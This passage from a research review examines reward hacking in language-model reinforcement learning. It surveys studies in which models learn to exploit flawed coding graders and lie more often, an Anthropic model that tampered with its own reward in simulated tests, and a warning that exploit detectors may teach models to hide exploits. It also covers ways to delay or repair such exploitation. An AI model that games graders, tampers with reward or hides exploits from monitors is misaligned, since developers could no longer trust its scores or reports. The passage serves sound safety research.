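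The extra reward in the single-domain runs didn't produce better benchmark scores, but exploitation is only one possible reason. A model can also get more reward by becoming familiar with its training prompts. The mixed model had less chance to do so because only 29% of its prompts were instruction following. With the same number of prompts per step, a mixed run of 1,000 steps would include as many of these prompts as a single-domain run of 290 steps. A single-domain run stopped at that point might have had reward and benchmark scores similar to the mixed run's. Ai2 didn't count exploits, which would have tested its explanation directly.

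The AlpacaEval result also has a simpler explanation. The mixture included chat prompts and a judge that rewarded good answers to them, so the model practised what AlpacaEval measures. But AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, and a model could answer these well and still neglect the request whenever a prompt contains constraints that a program will check, as in the flower shop problem. Testing for this would require judging the quality of answers to the constrained prompts.

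Chat scores can fall even when the mixture includes chat prompts. Ai2 lists a reinforcement learning set with 29% chat prompts for Olmo 3's non-reasoning models. During this training, the 32-billion-parameter version's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8, while its AIME 2025 score rose from 23.3 to 57.9 and its IFEval score rose from 87.3 to 88.8. The chat prompts may have prevented a larger drop, but there is no matching run without them.

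### Experiments that count exploits

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, varied the mixture and measured exploitation. They first trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution, a short set of written rules that included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained these models on multi-step coding tasks with exploitable graders. In some runs, they also included questions about the constitution, and a judge model rewarded answers that followed it. Responses to these questions made up about a quarter of the tokens the model generated at each training step.

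To count exploits, Khursheed and colleagues used programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an honest solution can't pass. On one set of these tasks, the original model's exploitation rate rose from 3% to 38% after training on the exploitable tasks. The models trained on the constitution also learned to exploit the graders. Adding the constitution questions didn't reduce exploitation, although some were about not gaming a metric.

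This is the most direct evidence against the idea that adding sound prompts reduces the effect of a flaw. The added prompts were short conversations, so the model could learn to follow the rules in conversation and still exploit graders in code. Mixing was also less likely to help because every coding task was exploitable. When nearly every task is flawed, a shortcut has the advantage unless the model already solves nearly everything. Khursheed and colleagues didn't test whether adding sound coding tasks would help, and they note that more constitution questions or multi-step versions might work better. They trained a small set of added weights on one model size, so larger models with full training could behave differently.

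In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used only coding tasks but varied the order of prompts, the number of rollouts and the learning rate. They ran 325 training runs on LeetCode problems with two known flaws, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For each run, they recorded the onset, the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the grader.

A model that exploited the grader more often before training didn't necessarily reach the onset sooner. Larger groups made the onset earlier, probably because they make a rare shortcut easier to find. If the model uses a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at a problem, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of containing at least one that uses it, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard also made exploitation worse. This result is relevant to schedules like NVIDIA's for Nemotron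 3 Nano, which moves from easier to harder prompts, although that schedule changes gradually and spans several domains.

Deng and colleagues then built a simulator that predicts the onset without training the model. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, an exploit and any other response. Each simulated step samples a batch of responses B and updates the probabilities S by

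$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. The α term strengthens or weakens existing behaviours, and the β term can introduce new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so an exploit on one prompt can make exploits more likely on others. The researchers fitted both terms to a few real training runs.

After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator predicted the median onset of exploitation for eight new training recipes on the larger one, with an average error of 11.3%. Predicting from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varied so much between runs. A developer who trains one model on each of two mixtures therefore can't learn much about the mixtures from which model exploits its grader first.

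They also used the simulator to search for a better order of the same prompts. In real training, the order they chose delayed the onset of exploitation by 96.6%. This is good evidence that a developer can postpone exploitation without changing the tasks or graders, but it doesn't show how to stop it permanently. The study also didn't combine coding with other domains.

### Whether exploitation spreads between domains

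A shortcut learned in one domain could do more damage in a model trained on a mixture of tasks if the habit carries over. In a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, models that learned to exploit graders in Anthropic's own coding tasks went on to behave badly in unrelated situations. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, summarises that study and reports some of the same effect outside a company's production training.

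*Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes a stronger case, in which Anthropic trained a large model on 80 production tasks it knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model took harmful actions, including interfering with its own reward, when these helped it succeed at a task. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought rewards beyond the current task. Anthropic deliberately concentrated the training on flawed graders, so the result shows what heavy exposure can do rather than what happens in an ordinary mixture.

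Khursheed and colleagues found that exploitation spread much less. After training on exploitable coding tasks, the original gpt-oss-20b exploited graders only slightly more often on short text tasks unlike those in training. Models trained on the constitution still exploited graders on the text tasks about half as often as the original model. All the models took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated agent tasks, but the severe misbehaviour the researchers tested for stayed near zero.

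In one of their measurements, a constitution-trained model lied more often after training on the exploitable tasks, but lying also increased after training on bug-fixing tasks without deliberate flaws. Some of the changes that follow exploitation may therefore come from reinforcement learning on code in general, which is why such studies need a control.

The size of the model, the variety of exploitable tasks and the amount of training could all explain why Anthropic saw exploitation spread more. Both results suggest that developers should test for exploitation outside the domain with the flawed grader. Training specialists separately might not contain the problem, because a coding specialist that has learned a shortcut could pass it on to the student during on-policy distillation. The comparisons of joint training with merged specialists didn't count exploits, so the size of this risk is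 unknown.

### Joint training and checking one's own work

*To Mix or To Merge* found that joint training made the model much worse at judging its own reasoning. The team asked each model whether its own responses were correct, then compared its verdicts with the true results. The table shows the scores when each model saw its full reasoning.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench v5 | GPQA Diamond | IFEval | Average |
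|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 91.8 | 95.7 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Weight merging | 93.3 | 95.8 | 61.1 | 79.1 | 82.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 91.2 | 94.7 | 71.4 | 66.5 | 81.0 |
| Joint training | 86.2 | 76.1 | 42.6 | 27.5 | 58.1 |

When the models were given only the final answer, the joint model averaged 73.9, up slightly from 71.8 before reinforcement learning. The merged model averaged 80.6. The team thinks the joint model learned to rely on superficial patterns in the text instead of checking the reasoning.

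The joint model's score of 27.5 for judging its own IFEval responses suggests a different problem. The model followed the instructions on 93.5% of IFEval prompts, so if the score is the percentage of correct verdicts, a judge that approved every response would get about 93.5. A score of 27.5 would mean that the joint model rejected most of its correct responses or often failed to give a usable verdict. The team generally attributes poor judging on IFEval to models approving a good plan and missing errors in carrying it out, but that mistake could lower the joint model's score by only about 6.5 points.

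Answer format could account for many of the failures, since training never rewarded the model for giving verdicts. Even without IFEval, the joint model averages 68.3, down from 87.0 before reinforcement learning. The drop is large, but it comes from a single joint run. Reading a sample of the verdicts would be the quickest way to find its cause.

These results don't measure exploitation, but they matter for graders because developers often use one model to judge another's responses, as the Qwen team did for Qwen3. A jointly trained model could solve problems well and still be a poor judge. The agent specialist had the best average, at 91.1, which its developers attribute to its practice at checking the result of each action. Agent tasks also made up 12% of the joint mixture, but that didn't prevent the drop.

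### Repairing the grader

Changing the mixture mostly changes how often the model can use a flaw in a grader, while repairing the grader removes the reward for using it. In the earlier example, 20% of coding tasks had a flaw and ordinary attempts passed 10% of the time. Halving code's share of the mixture halves the speed at which the shortcut spreads. Cutting the flaw rate to 5% makes the shortcut's average advantage negative, so the model uses it less and less. Changing the mixture to include easier coding problems can have the same effect, because at a pass rate of 30% ordinary attempts earn more than the shortcut. Neither of these last two changes works if the model can recognise the remaining flawed tasks and use the shortcut only on those.

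*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how Xiaomi repaired its coding tasks. The company first removed ways for the model to find existing solutions. It then had an agent search for remaining flaws and fixed those the agent found, repeating this until the agent could no longer exploit any of the tasks. It kept auditing responses during training. Xiaomi also added examples based on earlier exploits to a previous training stage, to make the model less inclined to look for shortcuts.

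The number of flaws such a search finds depends on how strong its attacker is. In Rajan's audit, a stronger attacker raised the measured flaw rate on SWE-bench Verified from 22.4% to 57.8%. The model being trained may itself become a stronger attacker, so developers need to repeat the search as it improves. Audits can also report flaws that don't exist. When Rajan's attacker couldn't see the correct fix, 31% of its apparent exploits were actually that fix. Running the code and comparing its behaviour with that of the correct fix removes these false alarms.

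Graders for open-ended tasks are harder to repair because no program can determine whether an answer is good. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a model trained with rubrics covered 5.5 points more of the rubric than before training but scored 28.1 points lower on criteria written by physicians, as judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With a judge from the same family as the training grader, the gain was 17.7 points and the loss only 8.2. Developers should therefore measure over-optimisation with a judge unrelated to the one used in training.

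Redesigning the rubric raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the physicians' criteria from 29.5 to 45.8, averaged over three training seeds. Grouping the original criteria alone accounted for 11.4 of those 16.3 points. Adding mathematics or code to the mixture would have left the faulty rubric in place. Pyatkin and colleagues' combined reward also repaired the grader itself, because it judged the quality of the same responses that it checked for constraints.

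Deng and colleagues warn that adding an exploit detector to the reward may teach the model to hide its exploits from the detector. They also note that flaws become harder to find and fix as training tasks get more complex. For flaws that remain, they used their simulator to identify the prompts that contributed most to exploitation. Acting on the simulator's predictions delayed exploitation in real training and improved the model's performance on the tasks.
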